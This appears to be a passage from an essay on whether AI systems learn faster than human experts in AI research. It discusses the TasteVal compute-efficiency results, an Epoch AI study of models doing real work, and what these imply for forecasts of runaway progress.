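*TasteVal* (October 2026) comes closest to measuring what researchers learn per unit of experience. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The AI model or human expert being tested designs the experiments, the same coding agent runs them for everyone, and the model or expert then interprets the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the test, recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

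That baseline needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For Claude Fable 5.1, the next model reported, the ratio was about 1.7 on the seven tasks it attempted, but the interval included values below 1. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

This result mainly supports faster learning per unit of experience, though a higher starting level could explain part of it. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their field before they began, but a model trained on far more of the literature might still choose a better first experiment. The full record of each attempt could help separate these explanations. A head start worth a fixed number of computing hours would matter less as the attempt went on. If the model learned faster, it would keep needing the same fraction of the expert's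 computing time to match the expert's results, and if its curve were also steeper, that fraction would keep falling.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that efficiency with experimental compute had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores had doubled only every 14.6 months. These trends imply that each doubling of efficiency has recently come with a rise of only about 15% in the final score. That is weak evidence against a steeper slope or a later plateau, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks where the best possible score is far above what experts achieve.

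Gains from one model to the next could still have much the same effect as a steeper curve. Judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of effective compute has recently come with roughly a doubling of what models get from their experiments. If that continued across all AI research, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress much less.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's probability that better research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and the recent trend covers less than a year. The tasks they used also have quick feedback and easily checked results, which probably favours AI systems.

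Results differ on less structured work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

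The models relied on their first attempts, which suggests that they learned less from experience than they could have. They also reused existing ideas, as one would expect of researchers who start at a high level because they know the literature well, but plateau early. Epoch AI's findings therefore don't support a steeper slope or a later plateau for current models. They are compatible with the *TasteVal* result if AI systems learn quickly when an experiment returns a clear score but poorly when they have to judge for themselves what counts as progress.

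A later plateau is the hardest of the four changes to demonstrate. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, producing about 130 billion tokens. At the rate Chan and colleagues use, that equals about 260,000 days of expert work. The agents went beyond what mathematicians had achieved, but this doesn't establish a later plateau, because people might have found the proof eventually and an ordinary curve also predicts large gains from that much extra effort.
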